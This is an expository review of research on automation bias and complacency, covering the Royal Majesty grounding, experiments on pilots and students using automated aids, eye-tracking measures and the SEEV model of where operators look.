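# Information Sampling and Attentional Capture in the Use of Automated Aids

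## What is the claim, and how can attention to raw data be measured?

An automated aid is any system that gives an alert, a diagnosis, a recommendation, a mark on an image or a written answer to a person who then decides what to do. Examples include the warning computer in a cockpit, software that circles suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the AI summary at the top of a page of search results. Aids make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is that the person can look at the evidence and overrule the aid. Since the 1990s, psychologists have argued that this safeguard is weaker than it seems, because people who have an aid look less at the evidence and therefore miss the aid's mistakes.

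The claim that people make errors because they look less at the raw data needs its own proof. People might look less without making more errors, or they might look less but make errors for some other reason.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed it was 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

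The ship had left Bermuda for Boston the day before, on an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. According to a letter of recommendations from the NTSB, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known one using only speed and heading, and so ignores drift. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch and kept steering by these estimates. For about 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship off its route while the map on the bridge showed it on track.

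The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, much like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on showed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant. They read coordinates off the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

The crew had other evidence of the ship's position. A second receiver, Loran-C, which works from radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified to not checking the GPS against Loran-C. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that ships on the proper route do not normally see, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports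 but did nothing. When an expected buoy did not appear, the officer told the captain that it had appeared, and later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

Most of the terms used in this research apply to this case. *Raw data* are the evidence relevant to an aid's output that the person could inspect directly, here the Loran-C readings, the buoys, the lights and the depth of the water. The *automated cue* is the aid's output as presented to the person, here the ship's position on the electronic map. *Information sampling* means looking at or opening items of raw data one after another, and a *cross-check* is sampling them to test the aid's output before acting on it.

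A cross-check works only if its data come from a source other than the aid. The captain had ordered the officers to plot positions by hand, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotted positions were bound to agree with the map. An alarm on the autopilot had the same weakness. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but after the cable came loose, both positions relied on the same compass and speed log, so they matched almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent.

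A person makes an *omission error* by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a *commission error* by following the aid's output when it is wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made both. They didn't notice a problem while no alarm sounded, and they steered by a false position.

### Not looking, and looking but discounting

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the general tendency automation bias. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Under this definition, the cue replaces the person's own search, and the seeking and the processing can fail separately.

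The difference matters for commission errors. A person who follows a wrong aid may never have looked at the contradicting evidence, or may have taken it in but given it too little weight, which is *discounting*. The second officer's unread Loran-C fits the first case. The excuse for the missing buoy looks more like discounting, since the officer knew that the buoy had not appeared and explained it away. Getting people to look should prevent most commission errors if most come from not looking, but it will not help much if most come from discounting.

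Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments, tried to find out which it is. In the first experiment 80 students did a simulated flying task: they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points along a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. On six of the 100 events it stayed silent. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six more occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not. (The aid still helped on the whole. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.)

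These numbers show that the aid caused errors, but not whether the students looked at the raw data, because nobody recorded their eye movements. A student who obeyed a false gauge warning could have skipped the gauge, or could have looked at it and trusted the aid instead.

Skitka ran three further studies on paper, with 70, 69 and 61 students, that gave students all the information, so they didn't have to look for it. In one, students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The text also stated how often the computer and the gauges were each right, and these figures varied in a balanced way across choices. The other scenarios involved an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed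 the gauges, so people with no preference would average zero. The averages were 0.01 for the plane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so the students as a group did not favor the computer when they could see both sources. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from a "short-circuited analysis", meaning a failure to check, and not from discounting.

What people say they would do in a scenario is limited evidence of what they would do at a real display. The scenarios show how people weigh two sources when they are given both, along with a reliability figure for each. On a busy display, they have no such figure, and the gauge is one of several things to watch. The average scores also don't show how students differed. In the plane scenario, scores clustered on either side of zero, with some students favoring the computer and others the gauges. Someone who favored the computer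 could well discount a gauge on a real display.

In the car and reactor scenarios, students tended to follow whichever source recommended action. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the flying task, the wrong recommendations had generally been to act, while the gauges implied that no action was needed. Some of the commission errors in that task may therefore come from a preference for action, unrelated to automation or to where people looked.

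Later writers often define automation bias more loosely. The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls it the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The NTSB similarly listed the officers' "overreliance" first among the probable causes of the grounding, together with poor training, faulty design and the second officer's inaction. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because they think it presupposes a cause, when several mechanisms can produce the same error. They also think it encourages organizations to turn to training and new procedures, which do not address all of those mechanisms. The objection seems right, at least for research on attention, because "over-reliance" describes what the person did with the output without specifying whether they looked at the raw data.

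### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Before 2010 researchers mostly studied automation bias apart from *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less often than some standard requires. (Whether a person who falls short of the standard is making a mistake is a separate dispute.) Work on complacency came from monitoring tasks, where an operator watches over a machine, and work on automation bias came from decision aids. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that the two overlap and that attention plays the central role in each. Their model is a chain:

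1. Properties of the system, such as how reliable it has been, and of the person, such as a general attitude to technology, create a readiness to pay less attention to this particular aid.
2. The task decides whether that readiness turns into behavior. The review found complacency under multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention.
3. Attention then changes in one of two ways. The person samples fewer raw data, or samples them and processes them less attentively.
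4. The person loses situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next.
5. An omission or commission error follows, but only if the aid fails.

Two feedback loops run from the end of the chain back to the start. When the aid works, inattention does no harm, and each uneventful use makes the person more likely to pay less attention the next time. When the aid fails and the person notices, trust drops and checking rises again. Since most aids rarely fail, the first loop runs nearly all the time. The NTSB's account of the *Royal Majesty* fits this well. The GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years, and the investigators concluded that the officers may have come to think a second source of position unnecessary. The case also shows that the second loop is weak because it depends on someone noticing the failure. The GPS failed within an hour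 of departure, but nobody noticed, so each calm hour afterwards seemed to confirm that it was working.

The model covers only errors that arise through attention. A person can also make the same error because they have no access to the raw data, because they read a display correctly but don't know what it implies, or because they prefer to act, as in Skitka's scenarios. All of these cases can look alike in an accident report because the last step is the same.

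The model is useful because it predicts how people behave before any error occurs. If it is right, people with a reliable aid should already be sampling the raw data less, or less attentively, while the aid is working correctly, and those who sample least should do worst when it fails. Testing this requires a measure of attention that does not depend on the error.

### What an eye tracker records

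The most direct candidate is the eye. An eye tracker records *fixations*, pauses of the eyes on one spot. Researchers divide the display into *areas of interest*, for example one for each instrument, and work out for each area how often and how long people looked at it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, went through the measures in use in aviation. The main ones differ in what they can miss:

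- Fixation counts and viewing time, often as a percentage of the whole task, show how a person divides looking among the areas. They discard the moment. A pilot can spend 30% of a flight on the main display and still not look at it in the ten seconds after a mode has changed. For that, researchers have to line up individual fixations with events.
- The length of a single fixation is ambiguous. Some researchers read long fixations as deeper processing, while others have found that skilled pilots make short ones because they extract the information faster.
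- Transitions, the moves of the eyes from one area to another, show whether a person went from the aid's message to the gauge that could contradict it. This comes closest to recording a cross-check. But the same move can also be part of a routine scan, with no intention to test anything.
- Neglect latency is the time between two looks at the same area. It catches the instrument that nobody has looked at for a while. How long is too long changes with the phase of flight, so the figure needs a standard beside it, such as the predictions of SEEV, a model of where operators look.

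All of these measure *overt attention*, where the eyes point. *Covert attention*, what the mind is processing, can be elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman list several ways the two can differ. During long stretches of monitoring, pilots' minds wander to a vacation or their family while their eyes are on the instruments, although they seem able to suppress this when they expect a short and important period. A pilot may also stare at a display while listening to a complicated radio clearance. Peripheral vision can pick up a moving speed indicator without any fixation on it, so a missing fixation is not conclusive evidence that the pilot missed the movement.

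People can look attentively and still miss what is in front of them. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which Simons and Chabris (1999) asked viewers to follow part of the action in a video, and nearly half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* may have missed the SOL and DR letters in the same way. Nobody tracked their eyes, but they could hardly have read the coordinates without looking within an inch or two of the letters. An eye tracker with one area of interest for the whole receiver would probably have recorded a check every hour.

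The clearest evidence that looking is not enough comes from a simulator experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), which Mumaw and Billman describe. The experimenters put a Boeing 747-400 into an altitude mode in which it would not begin its descent at the planned point. Of 20 pilots, four made sure the correct mode was in place in time. Nine of the other 16 fixated the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose plane failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it hadn't. Judged by a count of fixations, those nine would have appeared to monitor properly. They may have looked at the mode without taking it in, or read it correctly without knowing what it would do.

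### Clicks, questions and other substitutes

Another method is to hide the raw data until people ask for them. In the AutoCAMS experiments, operators of a simulated spacecraft life-support system had to click to see a reading. Studies of AI search can do the same by logging which source documents a reader opens. A click log shows exactly what a person could have known before deciding, and a click is harder to make by accident than a glance.

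Hiding the data behind a click changes the task. A glance at an open gauge takes a fraction of a second, while a click requires a decision and a hand movement, so people may skip checks they would have made on an open display. The effort required does seem to affect how much people check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of studies on AI search and advice, found the more reliable effects in features of an answer that make checking easier, such as sources. Click rates from one display therefore do not carry over to another. A click, like a fixation, also shows only that the item was in front of the person.

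The time a reader keeps each item open helps a little in measuring attention. Someone who closes a two-page document after one second has not read it. Keeping it open for a long time proves less, because the reader may have been thinking about the document, struggling with it or distracted. Reading time also depends on expertise, since an expert may need only a moment for what takes a beginner a minute.

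Researchers can measure what operators took in by questioning them. Some blank the display in the middle of the task and ask for the current value of, say, the altitude. Others wait until the end, but Mumaw and Billman point out that the answers then depend on memory as well as awareness, since a person who took in a reading may have forgotten it ten minutes later. Questions during the task avoid most of this problem, but they interrupt the work and give people a reason to monitor the display just to answer them. Neither method shows where the knowledge came from. An operator who reports the correct pressure may have read the gauge or may be repeating the aid's message, and researchers can tell which only when the gauge and the aid disagree.

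Asking people how much they checked, or how far they trust the aid, is easier but less reliable. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers can only infer, from the behavior it may or may not produce. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who described themselves as more reliant on an AI system made less use of the underlying evidence, but the correlation was only −.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. People's accounts of specific checks can also be wrong. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 in the evening before the grounding and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship had been drifting off course for more than a day. The NTSB thought that officers who regularly compared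 the two could not have missed the discrepancy, and it concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

The remaining option is to infer attention from what people do. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the gold standard for judging a pilot's awareness, since a pilot who corrects a wrong mode has very probably seen and understood it. This is sensible for training pilots, but it is circular when the question is whether less looking causes errors, because it infers attention from the outcome that attention is meant to explain. Correct decisions are also misleading when the aid is usually right, because a person who accepts every answer without reading it will score well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* therefore treats final accuracy as only an indirect sign of checking.

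Researchers can combine measures so that each covers a gap in another. Sarter and colleagues recorded pilots' eye movements and control actions, and also asked the pilots how each mode behaves. A pilot who never fixated on the mode had little chance of catching the problem. If a pilot fixated on it but could not explain what it would do at the point of descent, the pilot needed better knowledge of the autopilot, and a second look would probably not have helped.

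## What determines where an operator looks?

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a reliable aid reduces attention to the raw data. The model does not specify how large this reduction is, or separate the effect of the aid's reliability from the effects of a bright alert or data that are hard to access. Theories of visual sampling can estimate the size of the reduction and separate these effects. Research on these theories began with people watching dials without an aid.

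### Senders's dials

In 1964 John Senders, a human-factors researcher, published an experiment in which five students watched four dials with unpredictably moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day on 30 days, while a film camera sampled their eye movements. The dials differed in *bandwidth*, the highest frequency in a signal, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz (cycles per second).

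Senders took the prediction from the sampling theorem of Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, which engineers use to decide how often to measure a signal. To reconstruct the signal, they have to take readings more than twice as often as its fastest component repeats. Suppose the fastest swing of a pointer, to one side and back, takes 10 seconds. The bandwidth is 0.1 Hz, so a person has to look more than 0.2 times a second, or more often than once every 5 seconds. Someone who looked every 10 seconds would catch that swing at the same point each time, and the pointer would seem to stand still.

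The students came close to the rates the theorem requires. *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021), a thesis that explains and repeats Senders's work, gives the result as a straight line: looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44 × bandwidth, with a correlation of .98. By that equation, the students looked at the slowest dial about every 4.1 seconds, where the theorem requires a look every 6.25 seconds, and at the fastest about every 0.62 seconds, where it requires one every 0.78.

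The theorem also implies a limit on how much one person can watch. Each dial takes up a share of the person's time equal to twice its bandwidth multiplied by the length of a look. With looks of 0.3 seconds, the fastest dial takes 2 × 0.64 × 0.3, or 38% of the time, and all four together take 72%. If the total exceeds 100%, the person has to neglect something. An aid's display also has to be looked at, which takes either spare time or time from another display.

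In Senders's later experiments with six dials, the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61 × bandwidth. Students looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) every 5 seconds, although every 17 would have been enough, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) only every 2.1 seconds, about half as often as the theorem requires. Senders suggested that people forget where a slow pointer stood and look again. They may also read a pointer's speed along with its position, which halves the number of looks they need. Eisma thinks the six-dial task demanded too much attention for students to spread their looks well. If so, the number of dials must be the reason, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both versions.

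Senders believed that how soon people look again depends on what they last saw, so they do not look at fixed intervals. He compared the task to reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. A sensible person looks up sooner if the baby was near the edge of the pool, or heading for it, at the last look. Senders could not test this because the equipment of the 1960s did not record pointer positions and eye movements at the same time.

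Eisma did so, with 86 students who watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The line was almost the same as Senders's, at 0.20 + 0.64 × bandwidth. But students were also two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and a fast-moving pointer attracted looks even on a dial that was usually slow. They probably noticed the movement in peripheral vision. They also looked less at a busy dial when they had to move their eyes farther to reach it. The slope of the line was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle of the screen and 0.44 with them in the corners.

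The students caught only about half of the crossings. Those who more often looked at the right dial at the right time caught more (a correlation of .78), and their eye movements predicted their performance better than their answers to questions about the dials did. The task favors a strong link between looking and detecting, because a student who looked at the right moment only had to see a pointer cross a line, which needs no interpretation.

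In Senders's experiment, fast pointers also crossed their limits more often, so the students may have been following the alarms rather than the movement. Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, separated the two. They had 15 students watch four gauges over five days and varied how well a gauge's speed predicted its number of alarms. The correlation between speed and alarms was close to 1 for one group, about .75 for another and about .25 for the third. The groups learned at different rates and divided their looking differently. People therefore seem to use movement as a clue to where they will have to respond, and how they look seems to depend on how useful that clue is. This matters for aids because an aid can change where the operator is likely to find news without changing how anything on the displays moves.

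### The SEEV formula

Christopher Wickens, an aviation psychologist, and colleagues combined these influences in a model named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into software that simulates pilots and other operators. They write it as a sum:

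P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability of attending to an area of interest. The capital letters describe the display and the task. The small letters are weights for how strongly each property guides the operator. In this software, the analyst or the program sets the four properties as follows:

- *Salience* (S) is how much an event stands out. The analyst rates it from 1 to 4, where 1 is a change with no increase in brightness and 4 is flashing.
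- *Effort* (EF) is the cost of moving attention to the area, and is the only term with a minus sign. The program takes the angle between the current fixation and the area and divides it by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
- *Expectancy* (EX) is how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there. The analyst uses the rate of events as a stand-in and chooses none, low, moderate or high, which the program converts to 0, .333, .666 or 1.
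- *Value* (V) is the importance of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, summed over all current tasks. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of .8 and holding speed and heading .2. The front window has a relevance of .6 to the first and .1 to the second, so its value is .8 × .6 + .2 × .1 = .5. The main flight display matters only for the second task and has a value of .08.

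*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) describes a program that simulates looking. It calculates the attractiveness of every area about three times a second, and the simulated eye moves or stays put in proportion to the results.

Publications differ in how they combine the terms. Byrne and Kirlik give a version that multiplies expectancy by value and adds salience and effort as separate terms. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), which uses SEEV to rate the screens of small drones, has the same sum as Gore and colleagues. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), from the same project, allows either a weighted sum or a product.

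Another, prescriptive version describes where people *should* look. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) explains that this version leaves out salience, since a flashing light may have nothing to do with the task, and focuses on how often information changes and how much it matters. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria report that experts' looking comes closer to it than that of less skilled operators. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later used optimal sampling of this kind as a standard for judging complacency.

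### What an aid does to the four terms

The following example uses invented numbers to show how an aid could lead an operator to look less at raw data. A controller watches two areas, a raw radar picture and an alert panel that so far reports only equipment faults. Each term runs from 0 to 1, and each weight is 1. An area's share of looking is its score divided by the sum of both scores.

At first, the radar has a salience of 0.2, an effort of 0.1, an expectancy of 0.9 and a value of 0.8. The panel has 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, in the same order. The engineers then add an aid that flashes a warning on the panel when two aircraft are on course to collide. Each change in the table adds to those above it.

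| Situation | Term that changes | Radar score | Panel score | Radar's share of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | none | 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 75% |
| The aid's alerts flash | panel salience, 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| The aid proves reliable | radar expectancy, 0.9 to 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| The radar moves behind a menu | radar effort, 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 33% |

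The radar's share falls by more than half, although its value to the controller does not change. The example also keeps the panel's value the same, but a panel that announces conflicts is probably more valuable than one that only reports faults, and raising its value would lower the radar's share further.

A designer can tone down the flashing if that is the problem, or move the radar back to the main screen if the problem is effort. Neither change helps much with the loss of expectancy, which results from the aid working well.

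The salience step is less certain than the table suggests. Gore and colleagues assign salience to events, not displays, so the panel would gain looks only while showing an alert. Byrne and Kirlik report that Wickens and colleagues suggested a conspicuous panel may even get fewer looks than a dull one between alerts. This makes sense because operators don't have to keep checking a panel that will flash when there is something to report.

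The expectancy step has a deeper problem. Analysts normally enter the rate of events, and the aircraft on the radar move just as much after the aid arrives as before. If expectancy stayed at 0.9, the formula would predict a 60% share for the radar regardless of the aid's reliability. It predicts the drop to 50% only if expectancy means the chance of learning something from the radar that the aid has not already reported. Byrne and Kirlik's results with gauges give this reading some support, since their students did not respond to movement alone. An analyst who adopts it has to estimate how much the operator trusts the aid, which can't be determined from the display's properties.

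The choice between adding and multiplying expectancy and value also matters most here. Suppose the aid has never failed and the controller expects to learn nothing new from the radar, so its expectancy is 0. With the radar still on the main screen, the additive formula gives it a score of 0.9 and 43% of the looking, as if the controller keeps checking it out of caution because it is important. If expectancy is multiplied by value instead, the zero cancels the value, so the radar scores 0.1 against 0.74 for the panel and gets only 12% of the looking.

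Byrne and Kirlik compared the two formulas in their gauge experiment, in which correct responses earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the gauge. Adding predicted the students' viewing times better than multiplying. This result only weakly favors the cautious controller, because each group had just five students. The experimenters also gave every gauge some alarms so that nobody could safely ignore one, which meant the experiment did not test the case in which the two formulas differ most, a source that never seems to show anything new.

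### From looking to noticing

SEEV predicts how people divide their looking over a period of time. An operator can divide it sensibly and still miss a single event, such as an aircraft on the runway. N-SEEV, an extension in which the N stands for noticing, predicts such misses. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works.

A simulated eye first scans the cockpit according to SEEV. The program then makes an event happen somewhere, with its own salience, expectancy and value, and measures how long the eye takes to land on it. The eye takes longer when it starts farther from the event, so the program repeats the run many times to get a distribution of noticing times. Any run that takes longer than 7.5 seconds counts as a miss. If 400 out of 1,000 runs are misses, the predicted miss rate is 40%.

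In this model, an aid can cause misses without any change in the event. If the aid keeps the eye in one part of the cockpit, the eye starts farther from events elsewhere, and more runs pass the cutoff for a miss. This makes precise the claim that less looking causes errors, at least for omission errors. The model can't do the same for commission errors because it doesn't include a decision about whom or what to believe.

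### How well the predictions fit

The scanning part has the best support. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues had 12 instrument-rated pilots fly a high-fidelity simulator while watching for traffic and reading back messages from air traffic control. Information about traffic and flight parameters came by voice, on a display or both. In Byrne and Kirlik's summary of the series of studies that includes this one, expectancy and value explained about 80% of the variation in scanning in some of the experiments and about 95% in others.

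Those fits left out salience and effort, on the grounds that neither has much influence on well-trained pilots, so they support only the other half of the formula. Two of the three changes in the radar example act through salience or effort, and the evidence for those terms comes more from studies like Eisma's, in which students watched dials.

*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) tested SEEV in a setting closer to working with an automated aid. It compared SEEV's predictions with pilots' scanning in a high-fidelity simulator of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The correlation was .85, so the predictions accounted for about 72% of the variation.

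The modelers also tested the noticing part of N-SEEV against an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004). Participants in a simpler simulation had to notice changes in the small labels that show which mode the autopilot is in. The experimenters varied the clutter around the labels, their layout and how much the changes stood out. Across these conditions, the model's noticing times and miss rates each correlated above .95 with the observed ones. However, the modelers had run N-SEEV repeatedly to find the settings that best matched these data, which is how they arrived at the 7.5-second cutoff. The correlations therefore show that the model can reproduce the results after tuning, which is much easier than predicting them.

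*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* provides a harder test. Its authors collected 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened to pilots, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light, and pooled the miss rates. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. The authors then chose three comparisons for the model to predict:

- *Surprise.* Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first or only abnormal one they met, and 23% when it followed an earlier one.
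- *Location.* Among the later, less surprising events, they missed 41% of those inside the cockpit and 23% of those outside.
- *A guidance display.* Some cockpits had a "highway in the sky", which draws the planned route as a path for the pilot to follow. Pilots with this display missed 55% of completely surprising outside events, and pilots without it missed 33%.

The modelers kept the earlier settings for fixation rate and cutoff and ran N-SEEV 1,000 times for each of the six conditions. All six predictions came within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four came within 7. The correlation was .73, but with only six points, one that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the closeness of the predicted rates is better evidence.

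The model predicted the direction of each comparison correctly but underestimated the effect of surprise. The paper gives two possible reasons. One is that more of the pilots in the surprise condition had the highway display, which raises misses on its own. The other is that a *first failure*, the first time something goes wrong in a person's experience, may differ in kind from later ones, and lowering the expectancy from 0.2 to 0 may not capture this. The second reason matters more for aids, because someone who has never seen an aid fail may not think of the possibility at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

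The result for the highway display depends on the modelers' assumption that the display draws pilots' eyes inward. To represent the display, they raised the main flight instrument's value from 0.3 to 1.0 and its event rate from 0.4 to 1.0, and they lowered the value of the view outside. The result shows roughly how many misses follow if that assumption is true, but testing the assumption itself is a job for studies that track pilots' eyes.

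Later work has extended the models to other tasks and made them easier to use. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, report that SEEV and its noticing extension predicted performance well, whether people monitored displays as their only task or alongside others. Rheem, Steelman and Gutzwiller (2021), in *SEEV Modeler*, built a graphical program that lets designers run the model without mathematical software. The program fit eye movements recorded during driving about as well as earlier versions did. *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (2024) examines how attention shifts from moment to moment after a highlight appears, which average shares of looking cannot show. In its study, 28 people watched four simulated delivery drones while the icon for a critical event turned yellow half of the time. *Attune* (2026) still applies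 the four factors to people who supervise robots.

### What the models leave out

Analysts supply much of the SEEV model's input by judgment. They decide that an area has moderate expectancy or that a task has high importance, often by ranking the tasks and numbering them. Pilots generally agree that flying the plane ranks above navigating, and navigating above talking on the radio, but there is less agreement about priorities in other kinds of work. Schriver and Rantanen (2007), in *Evaluation of the SEEV Model of Visual Attention Allocation in ATC Applications*, identify uncertainty, time pressure and workload as particular difficulties in applying the model to air traffic controllers.

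The correlations also cover few areas, usually the main instruments and the window. If one area takes up a large part of everyone's looking, a model that gets that area right will have a high correlation even if it is wrong about the others, which may be the ones that matter for cross-checking. A backup instrument that gets 2% of a pilot's looking barely affects the fit, but a pilot who stops looking at it could miss a wrong position they would otherwise have caught.

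The four terms also overlap. Eisma points out that a dial with a high bandwidth moves faster and so stands out more, and that people may also think it is more important. Bandwidth therefore affects expectancy, salience and possibly value. The same problem arises with an aid's alert, which is bright, usually informative and about something that matters. A researcher cannot tell from the model's fit alone which of these properties made people look at the alert, although the remedies differ.

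Finally, neither model covers what happens after the eye reaches its target. N-SEEV counts an event as noticed once the simulated eye has landed on it in time, so it cannot represent an operator who looks at the event without seeing it, or who sees it but misunderstands it. Researchers had proposed the fit to SEEV as a measure of situation awareness, but Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, note that nobody had tested whether it predicts this. The 747 data from the experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens show why that needed testing. SEEV predicted well where the pilots looked, but nine of them fixated the wrong mode and did nothing.

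## Do controllers and pilots look less at raw data when an aid is working?

SEEV implies that people will look less at a gauge once using an aid has led them to expect nothing new from the gauge. The best-known experiment on complacency seemed to confirm this, but it did not record where people looked.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant at a low or a high level. For others, it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. Participants with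 constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with alternating reliability caught 82%, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes.

When watching the engine was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the routine was. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had two other tasks to watch and control by hand.

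Parasuraman and colleagues inferred from the missed malfunctions that people had stopped checking the gauges. But people could also have missed malfunctions if they looked as often as before and took in less. The alternating routine regularly had periods of low reliability, which may have led people to look more carefully rather than more often. Duley and colleagues (1997) lent this explanation some support by finding poor detection even when the gauges were superimposed on the tracking task, where people were already looking.

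### Engine gauges with an eye tracker

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) recorded scanning as well as detection. They too found more complacency with a highly reliable aid, particularly when operators had no explanation of the aid's behavior.

In a later experiment, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014, *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*) had 65 engineering students use an updated version of the 1993 simulation for three blocks of 10 minutes. The students watched four gauges whose pointers wobbled around the center. In a malfunction, one pointer jumped up or down, and the student had 10 seconds to press the right key. Four groups had a red alarm that never went off falsely but missed some of the 16 malfunctions in each block. Its reliability differed between these groups, and the students knew it was imperfect but not how reliable it was. A fifth group had no alarm.

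The eye tracker measured what share of their fixation time students spent on the gauges. This share was lowest with the two most reliable alarms and stayed about the same over the half hour. With the 75% alarm, the share was somewhat higher but also stable. It rose from block to block in the group with the least reliable alarm and in the group without an alarm, and these two groups ended at about the same level. The alarm groups differed while the alarm was silent but looked at the gauges about equally once it lit up.

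Onnasch and colleagues judged performance by how many malfunctions the student and the alarm caught together. By this measure, looking less did no harm: every alarm group did better than the group without one. But the measure credits the students with everything the alarm caught. Subtracting those malfunctions leaves the ones that students had to find for themselves:

| Alarm's reliability | Looking at the gauges | Unannounced malfunctions per student | Caught by students | All malfunctions caught |
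|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | high and rising | 48 | 73% | 73% |
| 68.75% | high and rising | 15 | 70% | 91% |
| 75% | lower, stable | 12 | 70% | 92% |
| 87.5% | lowest, stable | 6 | 46% | 93% |
| 93.75% | lowest, stable | 3 | 33% | 96% |

The fourth column is a calculation from the published averages. It assumes that every malfunction the alarm announced counted as caught.

The students who looked least were therefore in the groups that caught the smallest share of unannounced malfunctions. But they had the best overall results, because so few malfunctions went unannounced. On average, a student with the best alarm missed two malfunctions in half an hour, and a student without an alarm missed about 13.

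The 33% comes from only 39 malfunctions, three for each of 13 students. Unannounced malfunctions were also rarer in the groups with better alarms, and a rare event may be easier to miss even for someone who looks just as often. The averages don't show whether the students who looked least within a group missed the most.

Many real alarms are more reliable than these. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) with reliabilities of 87%, 98% and 99.7%, in which people caught fewer of the aid's misses as its reliability rose. They did not learn to compensate over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. The experiment assessed monitoring only through performance, so it extends the 1993 result to more reliable aids but does not show where people looked.

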